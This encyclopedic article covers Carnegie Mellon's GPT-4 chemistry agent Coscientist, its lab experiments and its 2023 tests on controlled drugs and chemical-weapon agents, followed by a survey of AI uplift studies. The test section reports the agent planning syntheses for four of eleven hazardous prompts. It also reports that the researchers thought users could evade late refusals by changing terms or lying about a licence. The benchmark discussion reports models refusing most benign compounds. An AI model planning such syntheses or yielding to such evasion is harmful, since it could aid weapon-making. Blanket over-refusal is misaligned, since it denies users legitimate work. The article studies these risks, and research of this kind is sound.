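# Coscientist, Carnegie Mellon's AI chemistry agent, and its tests on drugs and chemical weapons

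## How Coscientist worked and what it did in the laboratory

Coscientist is an artificial-intelligence system that plans chemistry experiments and writes the code for laboratory robots to carry them out. Gabe Gomes, a chemist and chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, built it in 2023 with two doctoral students, Daniil Boiko and Robert MacKnight. They first described it in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) dated 11 April 2023. They called it "the Agent" there and renamed it Coscientist in a fuller paper in *Nature* that December. In the preprint, they reported that the system had run two well-known reactions on a robot. They also reported how it responded to requests for illicit drugs and chemical-weapon agents, and those few pages are why Coscientist comes up in arguments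 about AI safety as well as in chemistry.

Coscientist is built on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets a good one answer questions and write computer code. On its own it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, such as a search engine or a robot, and allowed to choose its own next steps toward a goal. One of Coscientist's tools was a cloud lab, a laboratory of automated instruments that users run remotely by sending code. At Emerald Cloud Lab, the company that joined the Carnegie Mellon project, robots and technicians together carry out what remote users specify, according to IET's *Automated cloud lab will handle all aspects of daily lab work*. Software that turns a sentence into a chemical synthesis is clearly dual use, meaning that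 it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

Carnegie Mellon was putting $50 million of equipment into its own cloud lab, which users would have to control through code. Gomes said in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab* that the idea for Coscientist began with a worry that chemists would not bother to write that code. After OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a chemist could perhaps just type a request in English. The preprint appeared four weeks later, and that short interval helps to explain why its experiments are small.

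Google has a separate system with nearly the same name, Co-Scientist, which runs on the company's Gemini models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes its job as generating hypotheses for a research goal that an expert sets. Several agents propose ideas, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The output is a research proposal for a scientist to review, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). Carnegie Mellon's older Coscientist instead takes a reaction that chemists already know and works out how to run it on the equipment at hand.

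### The Planner and its four commands

Coscientist's central component is a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner. It receives the user's request and standing instructions to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all the quantities and then perform the reaction. It acts by writing one of four command words followed by a query or some code. Ordinary software detects the command word, sends the text to the matching module, and adds the result to the conversation as if a user had typed it. The Planner then writes its next step, and the cycle repeats.

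The GOOGLE command goes to a second language model, the Web searcher, which rewrites the query, collects Google's first ten results, discards the PDFs, opens the pages that look useful and writes a short answer. The Planner receives only that answer. Boiko and colleagues found the older GPT-3.5 about as good as GPT-4 at this task and much faster. Discarding PDFs presumably excludes much of the research literature. In the main experiment, the system relied mostly on Wikipedia, according to Stoughton's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the work.

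PYTHON uses no language model. It runs the Planner's code in a sealed-off environment so a bad program cannot damage the host computer, and it returns whatever the code prints, or the error message if the code crashes.

DOCUMENTATION exists because GPT-4's training text stopped in September 2021 and laboratory equipment keeps changing. Most of the experiments used the Opentrons OT-2, a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid with pipettes. Boiko and colleagues converted each of the 14 sections of its programming manual into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Software converts the Planner's query in the same way and returns the nearest sections, up to 7,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). Emerald's cloud lab was harder because it has its own programming language, which GPT-4 could not use without documentation. The researchers supplied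 a guide to every available function, the model picked the relevant ones, and a separate GPT-4 condensed the documentation for those functions into a sample block of code.

EXPERIMENT sends the finished code to the hardware. If there is no robot, it returns a written procedure for a person to follow. The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence to enhance chemistry research* (2023) quotes Gomes presenting this as a selling point: "You don't have to have robots or automation systems".

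The Planner receives error messages the same way it receives results, and this feedback is all that lets Coscientist correct its code. In one run, the Planner wrote a calculation that used SymPy, a mathematics package that wasn't installed on the machine. After receiving the error message, it rewrote the code in basic Python. The new version ran but printed nothing, because the Planner had written it as if for an interactive session, so it added a print command in the third version.

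A month before the preprint, *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such error messages helped the older GPT-3 translate chemistry procedures into a formal language for robots. On ten test procedures, GPT-3 produced no valid plans when its faulty plan was returned with only the remark that it was incorrect, but it produced valid plans for all ten when given a list of the specific errors. The checker in that study caught errors of syntax and missing equipment. Coscientist's Python module likewise catches only code that fails to run, so bad chemistry in working code produces no error message.

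### Planning a synthesis

The preprint's aspirin example shows the loop in its simplest form. The Planner first issues a GOOGLE command for the synthesis of aspirin. According to the search result, one molecule of salicylic acid reacts with one of acetic anhydride, with sulfuric acid as the catalyst, to give one molecule of aspirin.

Next comes a PYTHON command to work out how much of each ingredient 100 milligrams of aspirin requires. Aspirin has a molar mass of 180.16 grams per mole, so 100 milligrams is about 0.555 millimoles, and the recipe needs the same number of millimoles of each ingredient:

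- salicylic acid: 0.555 mmol × 138.12 g/mol ≈ 76.67 mg
- acetic anhydride: 0.555 mmol × 102.09 g/mol ≈ 56.67 mg

The Planner assumed a yield of 100%, "for simplicity". Once it had the quantities, it issued a DOCUMENTATION command for the laboratory procedure. The example ends there, and nobody made the aspirin.

The same routine did worse on harder targets. For ibuprofen, the Planner found the first step of a known route, in which isobutylbenzene reacts with acetic anhydride. That step produces an intermediate that needs further steps, but the Planner calculated the ingredients for 100 milligrams of ibuprofen as though it produced the drug. For the sweetener aspartame, the Planner proposed joining two amino acids but left out the finished molecule's methyl group, although the search result it had just received describes aspartame as a methyl ester. Its arithmetic was right both times. Boiko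 and colleagues acknowledge the missing methyl group and suggest that a suitable worked example or a connection to a professional reaction database would improve results.

For the *Nature* paper the group tested this ability more systematically. They had several language models write procedures for common substances, including aspirin, acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and scored each procedure on whether it would have led to the right product and how much detail it gave. The models included Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the open model Falcon-40B-Instruct, according to The Decoder's *Coscientist uses GPT-4 for automated chemistry lab experiments*. Two versions of GPT could search the web, but only GPT-4 with search produced an acceptable procedure for ibuprofen, Stoughton reports, so search alone was not enough. This test, like the earlier one, covered only written procedures. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik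 of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, told the magazine Chemistry World that the work shows "data from the internet is enough to be able to plan chemical reactions". That seems fair for reactions whose recipes are already online, which is what the group tested.

### On the robot

Coscientist first used a robot to draw a fish, after Gomes's group loaded the liquid handler with food colouring and a plate of 96 small wells and asked for "something cute". The preprint describes plainer versions of this exercise, in which the system was asked to colour every other line, draw a blue diagonal or draw a red cross. Boiko and colleagues call the resulting protocols mostly accurate. For these tasks the Planner had the robot's manual but no internet access.

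In a second task, which involved measurement, the Planner had to design an experiment to find the positions of a yellow, a blue and a red sample on a plate. It wrote code to move 10 microlitres of each sample to a fresh plate, dilute it with 290 microlitres of water, and measure how strongly each well absorbed light at different wavelengths. It received the name of a data file covering 41 wavelengths from 350 to 750 nanometres, along with a hint from the researchers: "Think about how would different colors absorb first." The Planner then wrote code to find the wavelength each well absorbed most strongly. The results were 530 nanometres (green), 430 (violet-blue) and 630 (red). Liquids that absorb those colours look red, yellow and blue respectively, and the Planner identified the samples correctly. The hint gave away the key idea, but the model still had to supply the physics.

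The main experiment consisted of two reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Both use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon atoms, and drug makers depend on them. Work on palladium-catalysed couplings won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Each reaction starts from an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule, such as benzene, with a halogen atom attached. The Suzuki reaction joins the aryl halide to a boronic acid, and the Sonogashira reaction joins it to an alkyne, which has a carbon-carbon triple bond.

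The researchers gave the robot a plate of stock solutions: one boronic acid, one alkyne, four aryl halides, two palladium catalysts, two bases and a solvent. A second plate sat on a heater-shaker module. The researchers deliberately chose this module because Opentrons had released it after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have learned how to program it from its training text, as it might have for the rest of the robot.

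The Planner looked up both reactions and matched the partners correctly, with bromobenzene for the Suzuki and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira. It chose the catalyst it described as the more modern and efficient of the two, and triethylamine as the base. In some other runs it picked a more reactive iodide, and in others it preferred bromobenzene because it is less toxic. Boiko and colleagues suggest that repeated runs would let researchers study the model's reasoning. The variation also makes a single successful run weak evidence about the next one.

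Designing the procedure took less than four minutes. The first version of the robot code then failed because it used a wrong name for the heater-shaker. The Planner issued a DOCUMENTATION command, found the correct name and rewrote the protocol, which ran. (Stoughton writes that the system "nailed it on the first try" and later describes this mistake. Both can be true only if the code does not count as part of the try.)

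The team analyzed the contents of the wells by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC-MS), which separates a mixture and identifies its components by the masses of their fragments. They detected the expected products of both reactions, but Boiko and colleagues report no yield for either coupling in the preprint. According to The Bradford Era, Gomes later showed reporters a video of a robot run and called its 55% yield "very impressive".

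The preprint groups this work into three tasks: searching hardware manuals, controlling a liquid handler, and solving problems that need several instruments or sources of data at once. The university's announcement, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), counts six for the *Nature* paper. Planning the synthesis of known compounds and running commands in a cloud lab became separate tasks, and Ben Kline of Emerald Cloud Lab joined as a fourth author for the cloud lab work. The paper also added optimisation, in which the system proposed reaction conditions and learned how well they worked from existing datasets, without anyone running new reactions.

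### How autonomous was it, and was it first?

Gomes told Chemistry World that Coscientist plans experiments, "executes them and analyses results". In the coupling experiment the work divided as follows.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reactions and the chemicals on offer | The researchers | Boiko and colleagues |
| Supplying the solutions and stating where each one sat | The researchers, with chemicals from other university groups | Boiko and colleagues; Chemistry World |
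| Finding conditions, choosing reagents, calculating volumes | Coscientist | Boiko and colleagues |
| Writing and repairing the robot's code | Coscientist | Boiko and colleagues |
| Changing the plates | People | The Decoder |
| Analysing the products | Boiko, with access to another group's GC-MS | Stoughton; Boiko and colleagues |

According to the preprint's list of contributions, Boiko also "assisted and oversaw" the experiments. So Coscientist worked alone only from the request to the working protocol. That intellectual work would normally need a trained chemist who can also program. The claim that Coscientist analysed results is true of the colour task, where the data went back to the Planner, but not of the couplings.

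Later writers use the word "autonomous" more strictly. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) proposes a five-level scale. At the third level, machine-written procedures control the equipment while a person authorises key steps or resolves problems. At the fourth, the system chooses and runs experiments within safe limits, using automated measurements as feedback. The couplings seem to fit the third level, and the colour task seems to be a very simple version of the fourth. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review from September 2026, concludes that Coscientist and similar agents "do not establish an unattended general scientist", and credits much of the autonomy in such laboratories to schedulers, calibrated instruments and other machinery around the model.

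*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, published in November 2026, describes a newer laboratory agent. It states explicitly that people designed and prepared the reaction plate and approved the campaign's limits, while the agent ordered measurements, analysed the results and flagged failed samples. This is nearly the reverse of Coscientist's 2023 arrangement, in which the model designed the reactions and a person read the results.

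Duffy's announcement opens with the broadest claim of priority, that a non-organic intelligent system had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with the University of Liverpool's *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), which describes a robot that ran 688 experiments over eight days in search of better catalysts for making hydrogen, with an algorithm choosing what to try next. Outside chemistry, Aberystwyth University's *First science discovery for robot* (2009) describes Adam, a machine that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, devised and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Neither robot used a language model or took requests in plain English, but the announcement's opening sentence does not mention those features.

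Stoughton makes a different claim, that AI-written code had never before controlled laboratory robots of this kind. Skreta and colleagues had come close in March 2023, when a robot arm carried out their GPT-3 plans, mixing red-cabbage juice with vinegar or baking soda to change its colour, and making lemonade. But in their system a person supplied the procedure and the model translated it, while Coscientist had to find the procedure itself. Gomes makes a narrower claim that holds up better, that no machine had planned, designed and executed this particular complex reaction before. Others were also pursuing the same general approach. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, presented a similar GPT-4 agent called ChemCrow, whose first version appeared the same week and did not yet control a robot.

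In December 2023 Aspuru-Guzik called the work "a good first step", noting that Coscientist had no published discoveries and that he wanted evidence that it was robust. The *Nature* paper covered only a handful of reactions, but Gomes said at the time that the system had since run more than 1,000 in a single weekend. In March 2026 he told Scientific American that the group had built one of the largest experimental datasets on the speed of chemical reactions, which chemists usually don't measure because it takes so much work.

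## The tests on illicit drugs and chemical weapons

The routine that planned the synthesis of aspirin would accept the name of any other compound. The last part of the preprint describes what happened when Boiko and colleagues gave the system the names of controlled drugs and chemical-weapon agents. The test produced only text, and nobody made any of the substances.

The compounds came from Schedules I and II of US drug law and from a list of known chemical-weapon agents. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sorts controlled drugs into five schedules by their medical use and potential for abuse or dependence. Schedule I drugs have "no currently accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse", according to the DEA's *Drug Scheduling*. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse and can cause severe dependence, but doctors prescribe some of them.

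No list of chemical weapons can be complete, because the treaty that bans them defines them by purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone makes or holds it for a permitted purpose. The same applies to a precursor, a chemical from which a toxic one is made. The treaty has schedules of named chemicals, but an unlisted chemical intended for use as a weapon is still a chemical weapon. A list of "known" agents covers only those that chemists and governments already recognise.

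Boiko and colleagues submitted the compounds under four kinds of identifier. For aspirin, these would be:

- the common name, aspirin
- the systematic (IUPAC) name, which describes the structure in words: 2-acetoxybenzoic acid
- the CAS number, an entry in a chemical registry: 50-78-2
- the SMILES string, which encodes the structure as a line of characters: CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O

The researchers wanted to see whether Coscientist would "carry out extensive analysis and planning" when given a substance's common name or another identifier, such as its registry number. A person who has never studied chemistry understands the common name but probably none of the other identifiers. A language model may also respond differently to a notorious name than to a registry number for the same substance.

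The tests used 11 prompts. Coscientist produced a synthesis plan for four of them (36%) and then tried to consult laboratory documentation to run it. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web for information about the compound. It refused the remaining two immediately, when the Planner recognised the common names "heroin" and "mustard gas".

The four runs that produced plans got about as far as the aspirin example. Like that example, they ended with a request for documentation, and only the EXPERIMENT command was left.

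Boiko and colleagues do not say in the text of the preprint how many of the four were weapon agents. The number matters because a plan for a prescription painkiller and a plan for a weapon are very different findings. In the caption to the figure that sorts the compounds by outcome, they call all the compounds "controlled substances", including mustard gas. The 36% therefore covers drugs and weapons together, and it can't be quoted as the share of chemical weapons that the system agreed to plan.

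### Why the refusals worried the researchers

Boiko and colleagues call the 36% "alarming on its own", but they were more concerned about how the system refused. In five of the seven refusals, it began work on the request and stopped only because of something it found online. In their example, codeine, the Planner searched for the drug, found its connection to morphine, and only then concluded that it could not continue because the synthesis required a controlled substance. Such a refusal depends on which facts the system finds and how the model interprets them. Boiko and colleagues thought a determined user could get around these refusals.

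They found the two immediate refusals more promising, but noted that the system could detect misuse mainly for already known compounds. This is a serious limit because, under the OPCW's definition, a chemical weapon need not be on any list.

Later evidence supports them on this point. Boiko, by then at the chemistry company Onepot AI, co-wrote *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), which includes a much larger test of refusals. One part covers established controlled substances and another covers designer drugs, most of them chemical relatives of controlled ones. Models score higher on the test's index when they help with harmless compounds and refuse to help with the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the established substances and about 67% on the designer drugs. Wang and colleagues conclude that its refusals may depend more on recognising known molecules than on assessing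 risk.

The complaint about searching first is weaker, I think one should say, than the complaint about known compounds.

The Planner had standing instructions to search the internet before performing a reaction, so a search before a refusal partly reflects its design. When a request contains only a registry number, it is reasonable to look the number up and then decline. The concern is how much the system reveals before it stops, so Wang and colleagues count a "partial disclosure" separately from a clean refusal when a model reveals relevant chemistry and then declines. The 2023 count has no such category, so its five late refusals could include both kinds.

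### What the count measures

The 36% figure measures how often the system went ahead, not whether its plans would have worked. The ibuprofen run reached the documentation step with quantities for the wrong molecule, so reaching that step doesn't show that a plan was sound.

The group later scored plans for ordinary drugs on that point, as Stoughton reports, but the preprint gives no such scores for the four hazardous plans. Readers could use such scores to decide which plans to trust, which is a good reason not to publish them, whether or not it was the researchers' reason. Without them, the four plans could be anything from usable recipes to nonsense.

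*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how well agents carry out harmful tasks as well as whether they refuse. It gave agents 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and imitation tools that could do no real damage. Each task had a checklist, mostly of fixed conditions such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, and an agent could earn partial credit. The benchmark measured refusals separately and checked every message for them, because an agent sometimes refuses only after it has used several tools, as Coscientist did in five of its runs.

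They also wrote a harmless counterpart to every task, on the same topic, to distinguish agents that refuse a task from agents that are unable to do it. Boiko and colleagues had no matched set of harmless compounds, although the aspirin, ibuprofen and aspartame runs show that their system did not refuse all chemistry. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 94% of controlled compounds at its highest reasoning setting, but also 39% of the benign ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused practically everything, including 96% of the benign compounds. If the tests had covered only dangerous requests, Muse Spark would look like the best model of the group.

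The tests also lacked a comparison with what people could do without the system. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as a search engine. To measure it, researchers would give the same task to people with the system and people with only the internet, then compare the results. Boiko and colleagues tested neither group. Their system got its information through Google, which anyone can use, so a plan from the system is not in itself evidence of uplift. The system might have provided considerable uplift by choosing among sources and doing the calculations, but the tests were not designed to measure this.

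### How far 11 prompts can go

Each of the 11 prompts accounts for about nine percentage points. The headline figure would have been 45% if Coscientist had complied with one more prompt, and 27% if it had complied with one fewer.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that on small samples the textbook formula usually makes this range too narrow and can even produce impossible values. For the 2 immediate refusals out of 11, for example, the formula gives a range from about minus 5% to 41%.

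Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for a proportion p in a sample of n is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), p = 4/11 and n = 11, the interval runs from about 15% to 65%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports tests of the same methods on samples as small as 15. At that size, the Wilson interval contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a standard t-interval.

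Even the range of 15% to 65% understates the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes a random sample. The researchers picked the 11 compounds by hand from two very different groups, and the compounds don't represent any obvious larger population. A different selection could have changed the result in ways the calculation doesn't account for. The result therefore doesn't support a claim like "Coscientist agrees to about a third of dangerous requests".

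Chance also affects the results because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Boiko and colleagues say that a high temperature made their system's choice of catalysts and bases vary between runs. Refusals can also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different outcomes on different runs. For one of the models at the highest temperature, a single run matched the majority outcome about 90% of the time.

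If Coscientist were equally inconsistent, one of its 11 results would probably change on a second try. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 is a much larger model and Larsen tested single answers, not agents that take many steps. The preprint's main text gives one outcome per prompt.

With only eleven prompts spread over four kinds of identifier, it is also hard to separate the effect of a compound from the effect of its name. Both immediate refusals were responses to notorious common names, and the tests don't show whether the system would have stopped as quickly at the CAS number for heroin. Wang and colleagues gave each model 282 compounds, nearly all in four forms, and found that the form affected refusals, but in different directions for different models and classes of compound. Their benchmark tests models without tools, however, so it doesn't show what an agent would do after looking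 a compound up.

Despite these limits, the tests show that Coscientist sometimes plans the synthesis of a controlled substance on request. One clear case would be enough to show this, and Boiko and colleagues report four. The sample is too small to estimate how often it happens, but GPT-4's own training evidently did not prevent it.

### How the researchers published the study

Boiko and colleagues put the study in the main text of the April 2023 preprint and included logs of the runs, but withheld the system's code and prompts. Outsiders could therefore check how the researchers had classified each run, but could not repeat the test on the same system. The prompts may have affected the results. An instruction to search first, for example, could turn an immediate refusal into a late one, and outsiders could not try the test with different wording.

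When the fuller paper appeared in *Nature* that December, the work on hazardous chemicals was in a supplementary file. In the university's announcement, Duffy describes this work as an investigation of whether the AI "could be coerced into making hazardous chemicals or controlled substances". That wording doesn't match the preprint. The system made none of these substances, and the preprint describes only a request, without coercion, for the four compounds that received plans.

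## Whether the tests showed a real danger

Coscientist's four plans don't show whether its help would have been useful to someone who meant harm. Readers of the preprint were arguing about that within a week. Later studies have measured how useful such help is, though with other systems and mostly in biology.

### The case for alarm

Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot still has to carry it out in the laboratory. Coscientist can do part of that work because it also writes the robot's code. If a hazardous synthesis worked as well as the couplings did, the user would need much less skill in chemistry and programming.

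Boiko and colleagues also thought a user could easily fool the system and get past its late refusals by changing the terminology or lying about holding a licence. They expected it to do even worse with unfamiliar compounds, especially protein toxins. They concluded that "guardrails must be put in place".

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, reprinted most of the preprint's account of the tests in *Using LLMs to Create Bioweapons*, posted on his blog Schneier on Security on 18 April 2023. He added that he was "not sure there are good ways to build guardrails" against such misuse. His title mentions biological weapons, but the tests covered drugs and chemical agents. Schneier gave no reason for his doubt, but a commenter argued that users can get round a ban on one subject by asking about related ones, and that a ban on everything dangerous would make the model useless,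 since almost any information could help a little in building a weapon.

Later evidence supports his doubt. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop US government investigators from developing detailed attack plans.

Before Coscientist, people already feared that AI would invent poisons that aren't on any list, and the preprint cites the 2022 study that made this fear widely known. Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, and were invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their software, MegaSyn, proposes new drug molecules, and they normally used toxicity data to steer it away from harmful ones. For the talk, they had it look for toxic molecules similar to the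 nerve agent VX.

MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included VX, although the researchers had not entered its exact structure. They also included other known weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX. Ekins and Urbina were uncomfortable enough to stop there, without narrowing down the list or testing any of the molecules.

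MegaSyn isn't a language model, and it produced a list of structures without instructions for making them. Coscientist finds recipes for compounds that someone has already named. The preprint also describes a benign test in which it tried both to design a compound and to plan its synthesis. Asked to develop a new anticancer drug, it looked up current trends in the field, selected a biological target, requested a molecular scaffold to build on, and tried to plan a synthesis, which nobody carried out. But Coscientist did best with reactions whose recipes were already online, and a newly invented poison would have no recipe there. The 2023 system, at least, lacked the step from a MegaSyn structure to a usable procedure.

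Jogalekar (2025) argues in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that newer tools are supplying that step. Police have uncovered more than a dozen plots involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, but he knows of no publicly documented attempt by an amateur to make a nerve agent. (Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and its own production plant.) Jogalekar thinks amateurs were held back more by a lack of precursors, which governments and suppliers watch closely, than by a lack of chemical knowledge. Software can now work backwards from a target molecule to possible starting materials, and some of its suggestions may be chemicals that are not on any control list.

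Such a chemical is still a weapon under the treaty if someone intends it as one, but a supplier needs a list to check orders against, and lists change slowly. Jogalekar notes that 27 months passed between the first use of a Novichok nerve agent and the addition of that class to the treaty's schedules.

This argument is stronger than simply pointing out that a model gave out a recipe, because it addresses the objection that materials matter more than information. Information about substitutes can change which materials a person needs. Still, Jogalekar cites no case in which anyone has done this, and a route that software proposes may fail in the lab, where an amateur would struggle to work out why. He concludes only that AI makes such attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable", and accepts that it may not lead to a spread of basement sarin laboratories.

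### The case for doubt

Sceptics point out that anyone with a browser could have found the same recipes. A beginner would also miss mistakes like the one in the ibuprofen plan. Another of Schneier's readers wrote that neither a language model nor the people who ask it for a bioweapon know what they're doing.

Someone with a correct recipe would still have most of the work of making a weapon ahead of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches in George Mason University's biodefense programme, raised this objection to the MegaSyn study, telling Scientific American that past weapons programmes have shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She also thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it could readily help to produce a weapon.

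Her objection also applies to Coscientist, whose robot only moved microlitres of ready-made solutions. Unlike a germ, a chemical can't multiply after its release, so an attacker has to make as much as the attack requires. The attacker would have to obtain controlled materials in quantity, survive the work and then deliver the weapon. Jogalekar disagrees about delivery, which he considers the easier part for nerve agents. The 11 tests covered none of these steps.

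The most thorough sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), covers research on whether AI raises the risk of biological attack. It concluded that current models "do not pose an immediate risk", a judgement from about the end of 2024. The last of its 13 authors was Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company.

Much of their criticism is about method. In one early classroom exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the organisers concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group did the exercise with only the internet, so the organisers could not tell what the chatbots had added. Later studies by the research institute RAND, with 45 participants, and by OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant difference.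 Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish the full method. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three later studies.

Peppin and colleagues also object that information is only an early link in a chain that includes materials, specialist skills, equipment and release. They found no study connecting better access to information with success at the later links.

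### Compared with a search engine

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Jogalekar accepts that precursors have been the main obstacle, and Peppin and colleagues accept that future models might raise the risk. They disagree about how much it helps to have a system that finds the right information, chooses among sources and corrects mistakes. Boiko and colleagues did not measure this uplift.

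OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came close to measuring how much GPT-4, the model inside Coscientist, would help someone make a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. In the study, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts, who had a special version that did not refuse to answer, and by 0.25 for the students.

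Neither gain was statistically significant, but a study of this size could detect only very large effects. The participants also used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools, which Coscientist had. OpenAI reports that participants found detailed protocols for quite dangerous pathogens online more easily than it had expected, which favours the sceptics. The evidence therefore suggests that a chatbot of Coscientist's generation offers a small benefit or none in biology, with a wide margin of error.

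### What later chemistry tests found

Developers often test a model's chemical risk by giving it exam questions. WMDP-Chem, for example, has 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every leading model tested beat human experts on this kind of assessment. Several also refused very few explicitly harmful chemistry requests, with DeepSeek-V3 declining only 3.3% of the set.

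A high score on such a test is weak evidence of danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses WMDP-Chem to test a new model, states that accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. For biological weapons, the report compares Beam with a model whose weights anyone can download, and calls Beam's added contribution immaterial. This differs from the comparison with a search engine, because a new model could help a novice a great deal and still add nothing if the older model helps just as much.

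The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on more practical work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting, in tests that include chemistry. This removes one of the sceptics' arguments from 2023, because it is no longer safe to assume that the model knows as little as the person asking.

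The best evidence on chemistry comes from a controlled study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science. Those in the chemistry part had passed at least one college-level chemistry course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with $7,500, covering every stage from acquiring materials to evading the police.

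One group of 47 people planned with an ordinary search engine, and another of 45 planned with an unreleased AI model. A third group of 45 planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The uplift counted as "material" only if the model improved at least one score by a tenth of its range, and the improvement was statistically significant, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

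| Field | AI-assisted plans rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The first and third rows show almost identical expert ratings but opposite results on uplift. Specialists judged about two-thirds of the AI-assisted plans in both fields to be as good as an expert's instruction, but in chemistry they found no technical advantage over plans people had made with a search engine. So even if a chemist had confirmed that all four of Coscientist's plans were excellent, that would not have established uplift.

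The chemistry result still gives some cause for concern. People who used the model to revise an existing plan improved the parts about carrying out an attack without being caught, and the improvement came close to the threshold. The threshold is also hard to meet, because a model that helped only with revision would fall short however large the benefit. Specialists estimated an average chance of 11% or more that an AI-assisted chemical plan would end in the weapon's release. This was below the study's benchmark from real attempts, but their estimates for mass casualties were above the corresponding benchmark. All of these figures are opinions about written plans, because nobody carried out any part of one.

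People with more training may gain more. The company Scale AI wrote DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve research or harm, with advice from a US government centre for AI standards. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 48% with AI assistance and about 32% without it. It does not state whether the unassisted group could search the web. If they couldn't, any reference source might have produced part of the gain. Models also frequently recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, as Coscientist sometimes did, so better models still have this problem.

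### Novices in biology

Biologists have tested novices in a real laboratory, which nobody appears to have done for hazardous chemistry. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless stand-ins and randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off.

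Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the sceptics' point about hands-on skill.

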